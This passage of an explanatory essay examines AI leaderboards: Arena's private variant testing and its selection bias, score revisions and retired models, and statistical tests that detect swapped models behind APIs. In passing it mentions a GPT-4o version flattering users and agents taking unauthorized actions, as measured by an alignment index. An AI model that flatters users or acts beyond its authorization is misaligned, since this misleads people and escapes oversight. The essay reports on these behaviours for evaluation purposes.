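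Singh and colleagues attributed 27 of the private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that process images, bringing Meta's total to 43. They write in one place that all 27 appeared in March, but their table of sampling rates lists two of them in February.

A model's answer about who made it is weak evidence, because companies build on each other's models. For example, two of the private variants identified themselves as Llama Nemotron because Nvidia had built them on Meta's Llama. The 27 variants attributed to Meta include seven, named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, whose attribution is based on only 18 replies in total. Without those seven, Meta would still have had 20, twice as many as Google. Arena's published response disputed several of the paper's other figures but not the count of 27.

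The script may also have missed some variants. The paper lists six unreleased Cohere models, while Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025. However, Arena's count ran a few weeks longer.

The researchers could not see the private variants' scores, which Arena gives only to the companies concerned. Outsiders therefore do not know how far Meta's best variant scored above its others, or whether the version of Maverick on the leaderboard was one of the 27.

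### Luck and real differences

Suppose a company submits *N* equally good variants. Their scores will still differ because different people vote on them. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score tends to overstate how good the variant is, just as the best record among five equally good weather forecasters tends to overstate that forecaster's skill.

The size of the effect follows from the chance error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that one of them is below $z\sigma$ is $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. The chance that all *N* are below it is $\Phi(z)^N$. For ten variants, this equals one half when

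$$\Phi(z)=0.5^{1/10}\approx0.933,\qquad z\approx1.5.$$

So half the time, the luckiest of ten equal variants lands more than 1.5 standard deviations too high. The average is close to this:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error of the best}]=\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz=c_N\,\sigma$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density, and $c_N$ is a number that depends only on how many variants the company tests. Combining it with the standard errors above gives the expected error in points:

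| Equal variants tested | $c_N$ | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The error grows slowly because each additional variant is less likely to beat the best one so far. Singh and colleagues prove that the highest of two or more independent scores is too high on average, whether or not the errors follow a normal curve, as long as the scores vary.

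New votes remove this kind of error. Suppose 27 variants all have a true rating of 1300 and each gets 1,000 votes. The highest-scoring one will score about 1322. If Arena then discarded those votes and started again with new voters, that variant would score about 1300 on average. If Arena added the new votes to the old ones, the excess would shrink more slowly. After another 3,000 votes, the old votes would be a quarter of the total, so about a quarter of the excess, 5 or 6 points, would remain.

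Real variants are not equally good, because a company trains them in different ways. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of their true ratings. The expected lead of the best variant over the average one is then

$$c_N\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2},$$

of which a share $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ is real and the rest is luck. With 27 variants, 1,000 votes each and a $\tau$ of 20 points, the best variant would lead the average by about 46 points. New votes would take away about 11 of those points. The other 35 would stay, because voters really do prefer that variant.

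Luck alone can't explain the gap between the two versions of Maverick. The best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points by chance, but the experimental version on the leaderboard scored over 100 points higher than the released version. Voters did prefer the experimental version, but its score misled people because Meta had released a different one.

### Simulated and real experiments

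Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the advantage of private testing. They created model variants with an average rating of 1200, simulated battles for them and recorded the highest score. Testing 20 variants raised that score by about 50 points. In a second simulation, a company whose models were weaker on average tested several and overtook a rival that had submitted only one.

A summary box in the same paper still gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants. Arena objected to the claim of 100 points or more, saying the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. That choice matters because, by the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while 100 points from 10 variants implies 65. The simulations show how the advantage works, but not how large it was for Meta or Google.

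The researchers also tried private testing on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice, without telling Arena that the two entries were identical. They stopped at two copies to avoid taking too much of the voters' time. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored in between.

Arena correctly answered that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. Each interval extended about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that error, the scores of two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 points is not unusual.

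But selective submission works even when the gaps between scores are ordinary. A company that published only the 1069 score would have passed four competitors on score without improving its model. A confidence interval accounts for the error in a single score, but not for a company having picked that score from several. Arena uses these intervals when it assigns ranks, so selective submission may affect a model's rank less than its score.

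The researchers' other test was closer to what companies do. They submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on different benchmarks. One scored 1059 and the other 1097, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions. However, the paper describes the two scores as the extremes of those obtained, so some of the gap is probably also luck.

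### Does the advantage fade?

Arena accepts that choosing the best of several scores creates a bias, but says it "quickly goes to zero" as new users vote. Arena calculated a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, compared with 14 in the table above. Ties would lower the table's figure because they add less noise than wins or losses, so Arena's estimate looks about right for variants of equal quality.

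Even so, the bias is largest at launch, when companies advertise their scores and customers and journalists are paying attention. Few people will notice if a score falls by 15 points over the following month.

The new votes also have to be for the same model as the earlier ones. If Arena had added votes for the released Maverick to the experimental version's entry, the score would have drifted down toward the released version's correct score. Until it got there, it would have been an average of two models, like the forecasting firm's 50%.

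Arena also defends the part of the advantage that does not fade, arguing that any large gain has to come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is reasonable if "best" means the one Arena's voters like most. Other users may prefer a different model if they are unlike Arena's voters, and there are signs that many are. According to Singh and colleagues, the site's users lean toward developers, and the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out work on long documents. One released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

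Singh and colleagues tested whether a company could train specifically for Arena. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from Arena battles. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
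|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions from Arena, but did not improve its general knowledge. Arena pointed out that another AI model had judged the answers, so the experiment did not measure a gain on the actual leaderboard, where people vote. That objection is fair, but the result still makes it plausible that a variant can gain a lasting lead on Arena without becoming more useful elsewhere.

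Private testing also helps with this kind of training, since companies can keep the questions their variants receive. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old questions stay useful for a while because users repeat them. In the sample Singh and colleagues analyzed, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

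Tuning a model to people's preferences is legitimate if the company releases that same model and presents the score as a measure of preference. Meta did not release the model it had tuned. Presenting the score as a measure of preference matters because people sometimes reward the wrong qualities, as they did with flattery in a version of GPT-4o.

### Who could test in private

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of favoring a few large companies through an unstated policy. They had found no private variants from academic labs. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It said large labs submitted more variants because they developed more of them.

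Both sides have a point. Arena had published rules for testing unreleased models, but in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants. A small lab could easily have read the earlier rules without realizing this was allowed. Even if every lab had known, few could have afforded to train 27 variants.

### Permanent publication or preliminary scores

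Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to stop companies from withdrawing a model after submitting it. They also asked for a public limit on private variants, suggesting three at a time for each provider. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 30, 2026, takes a different approach:

| | What the researchers asked for | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
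|---|---|---|
| Number of private variants | A public limit, such as three at a time | Several, subject to capacity |
| Withdrawing a private variant | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Scores of private variants | Public and permanent | Shared only with the provider |

The policy is stricter about models that are already public. Once Arena starts testing one, the company cannot stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

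Arena would have caught the Maverick problem under several of the rules. A company can put a model on the leaderboard shortly before its general release, but it has to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. It must make the model available within two weeks of the score's publication. If the released model is different, Arena takes the entry down until it can test the released version. Arena also takes the entry down if the company cuts off access within 30 days.

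The policy does not explain how Arena would discover a difference, so it depends heavily on the company's word. Because the policy also lets the company choose a system prompt for its entry, Arena could be testing the right weights with instructions that customers do not get.

To deal with luck, Arena marks the score of a model that was tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to use this label only for companies that tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The current rule is better because it applies to every model tested this way, but Arena no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

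Readers still can't see how many variants a company tried. If each entry included that number, they could use a table like the one above to estimate how much of a new score is luck. The number would also help them judge how reliably the company builds good models, which they can't judge from new votes. A company that reached 1320 points with its only model has probably found a more reliable way to build models than one that reached 1320 once in 27 attempts. That difference matters for predicting how good the company's next model will be, though it may not matter to someone choosing a model to use today.

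There are good reasons not to publish every score immediately. Early scores could reveal a company's plans, and outsiders couldn't check the score of a model they cannot use. Arena says it has always published results only for publicly available models. Singh and colleagues accept that models should be anonymous before release, so the disagreement is about what happens afterwards. Arena could publish the remaining scores after launch under the code names it already uses, such as "kronus" and "polus", which reveal nothing about the product. Companies would also need to register their tests in advance for outsiders to be sure that the list was complete.

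Arena says anyone can audit its leaderboard because it publishes its scoring code and some of its data. LMArena released the current code as a free software package, so outsiders can check the ratings calculated from the published votes. They still cannot use this material to count private tests if, as Singh and colleagues found in 2025, the published data leave out the battles from those tests.

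Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the companies that submitted the models. Its policy guarantees that every battle includes at least one public model and that at least 20% of battles involve only public models, so up to 80% of battles could include an unreleased model.

### Arena's paying customers

In September 2025, a few months after the dispute, Arena began selling evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. LMArena's *New Product* describes a paid service that gives labs and other businesses a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users, samples of the feedback, and guaranteed delivery dates. *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, a press release from January 2026, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use Arena's evaluations to improve their models.

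Arena's business has grown quickly. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports annualized revenue of $30 million at the time of the January funding round, which valued the company at $1.7 billion. By the end of June, that figure had reached $100 million, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this revenue depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

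LMArena promised to keep the public leaderboard free and to evaluate all released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised flexible prices for nonprofits and developers of open models. TechCrunch's podcast interview with Arena's founders, *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, discussed whether accepting money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. The episode's description calls the ranked companies Arena's "backers". But neither LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, which announced the January funding round, nor the report on the October round names any of the three as an investor. Their money probably reaches Arena as fees.

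There is no evidence here that Arena has raised a paying customer's score, and the private testing that Singh and colleagues documented took place before the paid service existed. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect Arena's rules than how it calculates scores. Large labs would probably find the site less attractive if they had to publish their poor results or test no more than three variants. If Arena charges for private tests, a limit would also directly reduce its revenue. Thomson was in a similar position with I/B/E/S, because the brokerages whose analysts it tracked also supplied its data. Arena could make the conflict easier to judge by disclosing which of the companies it ranks are customers and how many private tests each has run.

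## Leaderboards whose past scores and entries change

A score can also change after a leaderboard publishes it. The operator may recalculate every rating when new votes arrive, adopt a different scoring method, retire some models or replace the test questions. These changes are routine and usually justified. But someone who noted a model's score in March may find a different number in October, or no entry, and have to work out why.

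### New votes and old scores

Arena calculates all its Bradley–Terry ratings together, so votes on one pair of models can change the rating of a third. Suppose a leaderboard has three models, A, B and C. A has faced only B and won 640 of their 1,000 battles, which puts A 100 points ahead of B. B has also won 640 of its 1,000 battles against C. If the operator fixes C at 1000 points to set the scale, B gets 1100 and A gets 1200.

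The operator then retires A. During the next month, B and C fight another 1,000 battles and win 500 each. B has now won 1,140 of its 2,000 battles against C, or 57%, and its lead over C shrinks to

$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.57}{0.43}\approx 49\text{ points}.$$

| Model | Rating in the first month | Rating in the second month | New battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1200 | 1149 | 0 |
| B | 1100 | 1049 | 1,000 |
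| C | 1000 | 1000 | 1,000 |

A has lost 51 points even though none of the new votes involved it. It is still 100 points ahead of B, but the new votes suggest that B was weaker than it had seemed, so beating B was less of an achievement.

A's 51-point drop is a correction if B is still the same model. If B's provider silently replaced it with a weaker one between the two months, A lost those points because somebody else's model changed. On a real leaderboard, A would have been compared with many other models, and new votes on one of them would move A's score much less.

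Arena's leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, had a similar weakness. A model's score could drop just because the average of the other models changed. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Arena's announcements, Arena addressed this on November 18, 2026 by tying the scores to a set of established models.

### Models that stopped getting votes

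Singh and colleagues found that in spring 2025 Arena had almost stopped showing voters 205 of its 243 public models, though its published code listed only 47 as retired. They called the 205 models "silently deprecated".

At least nine of the 205 must have been on the list, because 205 and 47 add up to 252, which is more than 243. Arena had therefore retired between 158 and 196 models without listing them. That is still most of the leaderboard, but it is not evidence of concealment, because the list may have been out of date. LMArena later acknowledged that it had not maintained the old code since becoming a company.

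Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models, compared with 87.8% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source ones. Its rule allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered a better model for the same price or less. Singh and colleagues objected that nobody could check such a rule, partly because a model's price varies between the companies that host it.

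Retirement matters for the remaining scores because two models that never met can be compared only through shared opponents. In the example above, everything we know about A and C comes through B. Each link in such a chain has its own chance error. With 1,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of one link is about 11 points, and for a chain of *k* links it is

$$\sigma_k\approx 11\sqrt{k}.$$

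That makes 16 points for two links and 22 for four. If an operator retires models quickly, a new model can't be matched directly against one from two years ago, and the two may be connected only through several generations of retired models.

The chain of comparisons between models can also break. If no model in one group has ever faced a model in another, the operator could add 200 points to every rating in the first group and the ratings would fit the votes just as well. Singh and colleagues simulated seven models of known strength in 2,000 battles. The ratings ranked all seven correctly when every model could face every other, but put four in the wrong place when only a few pairings were allowed.

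Even with an unbroken chain, rankings can be wrong if voters start asking for different kinds of work. In another simulation, four models competed in 1,000 battles mostly on one kind of task, then 1,000 more that shifted toward a second kind. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the final ranking, placing D too low because it had missed most of the tasks it was good at.

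The simulations show how retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Arena's. The researchers used very few models and, in the second simulation, only two kinds of task. They did not show that Arena's real network of battles had become disconnected. Arena gives less weight to pairings that occur often, which it says keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. This weighting helps when some models have far more votes than others, but it provides no evidence of how a model retired last year would have handled this year's questions.

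In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to mark retired models and explain retirements more clearly. It did not dispute the figure of 205. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* set June 15, 2025 as the start of a public list of retired models. Its replacement, Arena's current *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy, keeps that list.

In its older policy, LMArena also promised that from July 1, 2025, it would publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that outsiders could reproduce it. The current policy offers only "a fraction of the data" and gives no reason for the change. Without all the votes, outsiders can't check a particular published score.

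### Reading Arena's changelog

Since July 2025, Arena has also announced changes to its methods in a public log, the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Most entries only report new models, but a few report changes that affect already published scores or ranks.

On July 23, 2025, Arena introduced the weighting described above. It warned that this would widen the confidence intervals and produce more ties, since models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. Suppose one model has 1310 points and another has 1300. If their intervals widen from 4 points either way to 6, they begin to overlap and the models tie, even with no new votes and no change in either score. This was an improvement because the old ranking had overstated how well the votes could distinguish between models.

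According to the entry for May 12, 2026, Arena had been turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models since March, but had not yet counted the votes. It then began counting new votes and gradually added those from March to May over the following month. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly.

These votes had two biases. People favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model they had just been chatting with. Arena added a term for each to its scoring formula, which in outline becomes

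$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B+\beta d+\gamma s)/400}}.$$

Here A is the model on the left, and *d* is 1 if the battle began as an ordinary chat and 0 otherwise. The value of *s* is 1 if A comes from the same company as the earlier model, −1 if B does, and 0 if both or neither do. The software estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ along with the ratings, so that a model gets no credit for its position or its maker. The new battles also contain more long, difficult and programming questions than the old ones. Models that Arena retired before March were not in these battles.

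The change on October 12, 2026 was larger. Arena had been measuring how well agents use bash, a program for typing commands to a computer, by counting how many turns a model took to recover after a mistake. It now counts mistakes per command. Take two agents that each run 100 commands:

| | Mistakes | Turns to recover from each | Old measure | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 1 | 4 | 4 turns | 1% |
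| Agent Y | 20 | 1 | 1 turn | 20% |

Lower is better on both measures, so Y used to be ahead and X is now. Arena also switched from simple rules to a language model for identifying mistakes, because the rules had misjudged some commands. It acknowledged that "many models have shifted".

Arena changed the measure's name from Bash Recovery to Bash Reliability, which helps readers tell the two versions apart. Earlier, on September 30, it had redefined Steerability without changing the name. The old version measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, while the new one also rewards models that need fewer corrections. Steerability scores from August and October are therefore not directly comparable.

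Arena's Alignment Index measures how often agents fail in ways such as taking unauthorized actions. Arena changed how the index detects these failures less than six weeks after its launch on October 8. The index had relied on users to object, but according to Arena's November 17 explanation, reproduced by Releasebot, language models from several companies now read each sampled session in full, and a majority must agree that the agent failed. This catches failures that users missed, so most models' failure rates rose, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. A company comparing its agent's October rate with its December rate could wrongly conclude that the agent had become less safe.

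Other entries are harder to interpret. On July 12, 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of claude-fable-5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. The model had been on three of them since June 10 and on the fourth since June 15. Discarding the earlier votes would be right if the model had changed or the June votes were faulty, but Arena gave no reason in the entry. On March 2, Arena added the date 20260207 to the name of an older image model, grok-imagine-image, and gave the undated name to the latest version. The new names are clearer, but anyone who looks up a February score under the old name will now find a different model.

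### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines each model's results into a single score called the Intelligence Index. Unlike Arena, the index mostly uses fixed sets of questions and tasks, which become less useful once the best models can solve nearly all of them. When the company moved to version 4.1 in June 2026, it said the newer tests were harder, more realistic and better at separating the leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

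Version 5.0, released in October, made larger changes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, three tests new to the index make up 40% of the score, and a harder version of a physics test makes up another 10%. Four old tests are gone. Only the version number in the name changed, and people often leave it out when they quote a score.

Changes like these can make progress look like decline. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although the newer models were better. The blogger also compared the same models' published scores before and after one version change and found that they differed by about 30% on average and by up to 50%.

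Artificial Analysis recalculates some old results. In September 2026 it found that a programming test had been failing correct programs that took longer than 60 seconds, so it raised the time limit to 300 seconds and regraded the answers. In November it regraded every model on the physics test after the test's creators improved the grading.

It keeps others fixed. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, rates models by comparing their work, so its ratings can move as new models arrive. The index uses the rating a model had when Artificial Analysis added it, converted to a number between 0 and 1:

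$$\frac{\text{rating}-500}{2000}$$

A model that enters with a rating of 1500 gets a score of 0.5, which is worth 7.5 index points because the test counts for 15%. If its rating later rises to 1600, the index still uses 7.5 points instead of 8.25. Keeping the original points prevents the kind of drop that model A had, but two models with equal ratings today may receive different numbers of points for them.

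When a test is removed from the index, its results no longer count toward the score. The company's version history lists what changed, but not which older models were run on the new tests in October, so a reader can't tell from it whether anyone tested a model that is missing from the new table.

Earlier tables are also hard to find. The company's website no longer showed them when datamager looked, so datamager had to recover four generations of the index from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages. Other websites have kept some too. For example, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) ("AI model intelligence index leaderboard") has a table of 201 models from May 31, 2026, about two weeks before version 4.1. Such copies are useful, but they exist only if somebody saved the page before it changed.

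For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses a separate Progress Index based on item response theory, a method from human exams. In a standard version of the method, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* and $\theta$ are both 1, the model gets 73% on questions of difficulty 0 and 27% on questions of difficulty 2. Its raw score has collapsed, but its estimated ability is the same.

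The calculation requires something that stays fixed, such as questions that appear in both the old and the new test. Datamager built a similar index that held the models fixed instead, reasoning that they never change. That assumption is safe for downloaded weights, but a name such as deepseek-flash has already referred to more than one model.

### Corrections and an as-was leaderboard

Regrading slow but correct programs was clearly justified. The test was supposed to measure whether programs worked, the time limit had caused working programs to be marked wrong, and Artificial Analysis explained the change. Redefining Steerability may have been just as sensible, but it changed what the score measured instead of correcting an error. Even a well-intentioned revision does damage when readers can no longer find the earlier score or tell that the new one measures something else.

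Leaderboards could avoid most of this damage by keeping as-was records, which I/B/E/S needed for the same reason. An as-was leaderboard would publish four things, and the two companies already provide some of them:

| | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Dated tables | Yes, as a downloadable dataset | Not on its website when datamager looked |
| Raw results | A fraction of the data | Scores on each test, but some tests are private |
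| Code version | Public scoring software | Numbered versions of the method |
| Reasons for changes | Changelog since July 2025 | Version history and announcements |

The tables should include every model, with retired ones marked instead of removed, and nobody should change the tables later. Arena says its dataset contains all historical leaderboard data. After the October changes, it also promised scores for earlier dates, calculated with the new methods. These will be useful if they appear beside the original scores, but if they replace them, the September table will contain scores that nobody saw in September.

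Outsiders can repeat a leaderboard's calculations if it publishes the raw results. For Arena, these would be the date, the two models and the outcome of each battle. Artificial Analysis can't publish its private questions without letting companies train on them, but it could publish the numbers of the questions each model got right. It should also keep the judgments of the language models that grade some answers, because it may not be able to get them again. It had to replace one grader after the provider began to retire it.

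Each table should come with the exact version of the code that produced it, even if the software is public, because the current version may give different ratings from last year's. The record of each change should include the reason, the affected models and how far they moved. For model A, the record could show a rating of 1200 as published in the first month and 1149 under the current calculation, with a note that new votes had lowered B's rating.

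Keeping old copies of a leaderboard doesn't require much storage. A reply to jimmy6DOF in *Historical Leaderboards* explained that Hugging Face made the results of its own leaderboard of open models public and kept the old versions. In *I Built an Auto-Updating Archive of Every AI Arena Leaderboard*, the developer Wu Long describes a program that saves ten of Arena's tables every day, covering more than 300 models. Wu Long built it after finding that Arena offered no historical data. Arena now does, and the daily copies can still show whether anyone has changed that data.

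## Testing from outside whether a model has changed or been swapped

Daily copies of a leaderboard show whether a score has changed, but not whether the model behind the name has. Outsiders have to query the model itself to find that out. A developer might compare an endpoint's answers in March with its answers in June, or compare answers from a reseller's "Claude" with answers from Anthropic's own. In both cases, the developer is testing whether the two sets of answers come from the same probability distribution.

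Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard problem in statistics. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability that one endpoint gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the same probability for the other endpoint. The tester starts from the hypothesis that nothing differs,

$$H_0:\;P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ in the test},$$

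and gives it up only if the answers would be very surprising under it.

### Why one different answer proves nothing

Suppose a model asked to name a color answers "blue" 60% of the time and "red" 40%. Two answers from this model will differ 48% of the time. If the provider replaces it with a model that answers "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%, an old answer and a new one will differ 52% of the time. A single match or mismatch is therefore weak evidence of whether the model was swapped.

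A hundred answers from each model are much more informative. The old model gives about 60 blues and the new one about 40. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than one comparison in 100. This probability is called the p-value. Testers choose a level in advance, often 5%, and raise an alarm when the p-value falls below it. At that level, they get a false alarm in about 5% of the comparisons where nothing has changed. The test's power is the share of real changes it catches, which depends on the size of the change and the number of answers.

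Setting the temperature to 0 does not make all this unnecessary, because even then an unchanged model sometimes gives a different answer.

### Comparing whole answers

Colors are easy to count because there are only a few of them. Two paragraphs from the same model hardly ever match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token. Their test checks whether answers from one endpoint resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other endpoint:

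$$D=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here *k* is the number of matching positions, *y* and *y′* are one endpoint's answers to a prompt, and *z* and *z′* are the other endpoint's answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers from the old endpoint match at 12 positions on average, two from the new endpoint match at 14, and an old and a new answer match at 9. Then *D* is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. If the endpoints were identical, the three averages would be equal in the long run and *D* would be close to 0. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

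To judge whether a *D* of 8 is large, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and calculate *D* again. If it makes no difference which endpoint an answer came from, the original split should look like any of the random ones. After 1,000 random splits, the p-value is the share that gave a *D* of 8 or more.

Gao and colleagues tried this on open models that they had altered themselves. Some were quantized, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save memory. Others had a watermark, a slight preference for certain tokens that lets software recognize the text later. The test used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and an average of ten answers per prompt. Its median power was 77.4%, so it typically missed nearly a quarter of the alterations. It did much worse against the mildest form of quantization. Swapping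 in a different model was easier to detect. Even with only plain text to compare, the test caught every swap except some between closely related Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results for the same test. On a smaller quantized model, the test's power never reached 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than chance for a test at the 5% level. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a host has not changed the model. The test could also show a large difference between two copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, because hosts run different software.

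### Watching a single token

Collecting hundreds of paragraphs every hour is expensive. The log-probability tracking that Chauvin and colleagues introduced in December 2025 needs only one token of output per request. Some endpoints return not just the chosen token but also the log-probabilities of the leading candidates, which are the natural logarithms of their probabilities. The tester averages these over repeated requests and calculates

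$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token *i*'s average log-probabilities on the two dates. Suppose one token goes from −0.5 to −0.6 and another from −1.6 to −1.4. *S* is then 0.15. In ordinary probabilities, the first token has fallen from 61% to 55% and the second has risen from 20% to 25%. Someone who saw only the chosen tokens would need more than 500 answers from each date to notice that fall reliably. Shuffling the samples gives a p-value, as it does for whole answers.

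To measure how small a change they could detect, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise. The slightest alteration was a single training step on one example. They then paired tests of altered models with tests of unaltered ones. Log-probability tracking gave the altered model the higher *S* in 91.5% of pairs. This percentage is called the AUC, and guessing would score 50%. Model equality testing scored 67.0%. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with model equality testing.

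The main drawback is that most endpoints do not return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, only 23% of the endpoints that answered returned them. Checking GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter also became more expensive on September 24, 2025, when OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output there, though not on its own service.

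Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved similar sensitivity with text alone. Their method, B3IT, relies on prompts for which two tokens are tied as the model's first choice. If token A's score is higher than token B's by $\Delta$ and no other token comes close, the probability of A at temperature *T* is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

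With an exact tie, A's probability is 50% at any temperature. If an update then raises A's score by 0.01, its probability at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25%, a change too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 99.995%, so a prompt that used to get both answers now almost always gets A.

Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round the scores, and small fluctuations on the server can tip a near-tie either way. To find prompts where this happens, the software sends random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. The researchers found at least one such prompt on up to 78% of 131 endpoints.

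For each check, B3IT sends five of these prompts three times each. If a prompt has an even tie, its three answers will all agree by luck a quarter of the time, so relying on a single prompt would cause many false alarms. The chance that all five prompts each give three matching answers is $(1/4)^5$, or about one in 1,000, but after an update that breaks the ties, this would happen almost every time. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.88, at $67 a year.

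B3IT compares an endpoint with its own earlier behavior, using prompts that produce ties on one model but rarely on another. It can therefore detect that a host swapped a model last night, but a customer who signed up after the swap will see only a stable endpoint.

### Counting choices from a short list

Checking whether a reseller serves the model it advertises requires comparing its answers with those from a trusted source, usually the developer's own service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a cheap way to make this comparison, called distributional fingerprint auditing. It relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick any number from a list, a model picks some numbers too often, and those numbers differ from model to model.

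The method uses five questions of this kind, three in English and two in Chinese, with options such as letters, numbers or colors. The tester asks the trusted endpoint each question 1,000 times and stores the counts as the model's fingerprint. The tester then asks the suspect endpoint each question 50 times, for a total of 250 requests.

Suppose one question asks for a random choice among 4, 7 and 9, with these results:

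| Answer | Trusted endpoint | Suspect endpoint | Expected from the suspect if nothing differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 700 | 23 | 34.4 |
| 4 | 200 | 16 | 10.3 |
| 9 | 100 | 11 | 5.3 |

The expected counts come from both endpoints together. The answer 7 makes up 723 of all 1,050 answers, so 50 answers should include about 34.4 of them. The tester measures the mismatch with Pearson's chi-squared statistic,

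$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}},$$

summed over all six counts. The suspect's counts contribute 13.1 and the trusted endpoint's 0.7, for a total of 13.8. With three possible answers, chance would produce a value at least that large about once in 1,000 tests, so the p-value is 0.001.

Now suppose the other four questions show nothing unusual and have p-values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The method combines all five with the Cauchy formula:

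$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p_{\text{combined}}=\frac12-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

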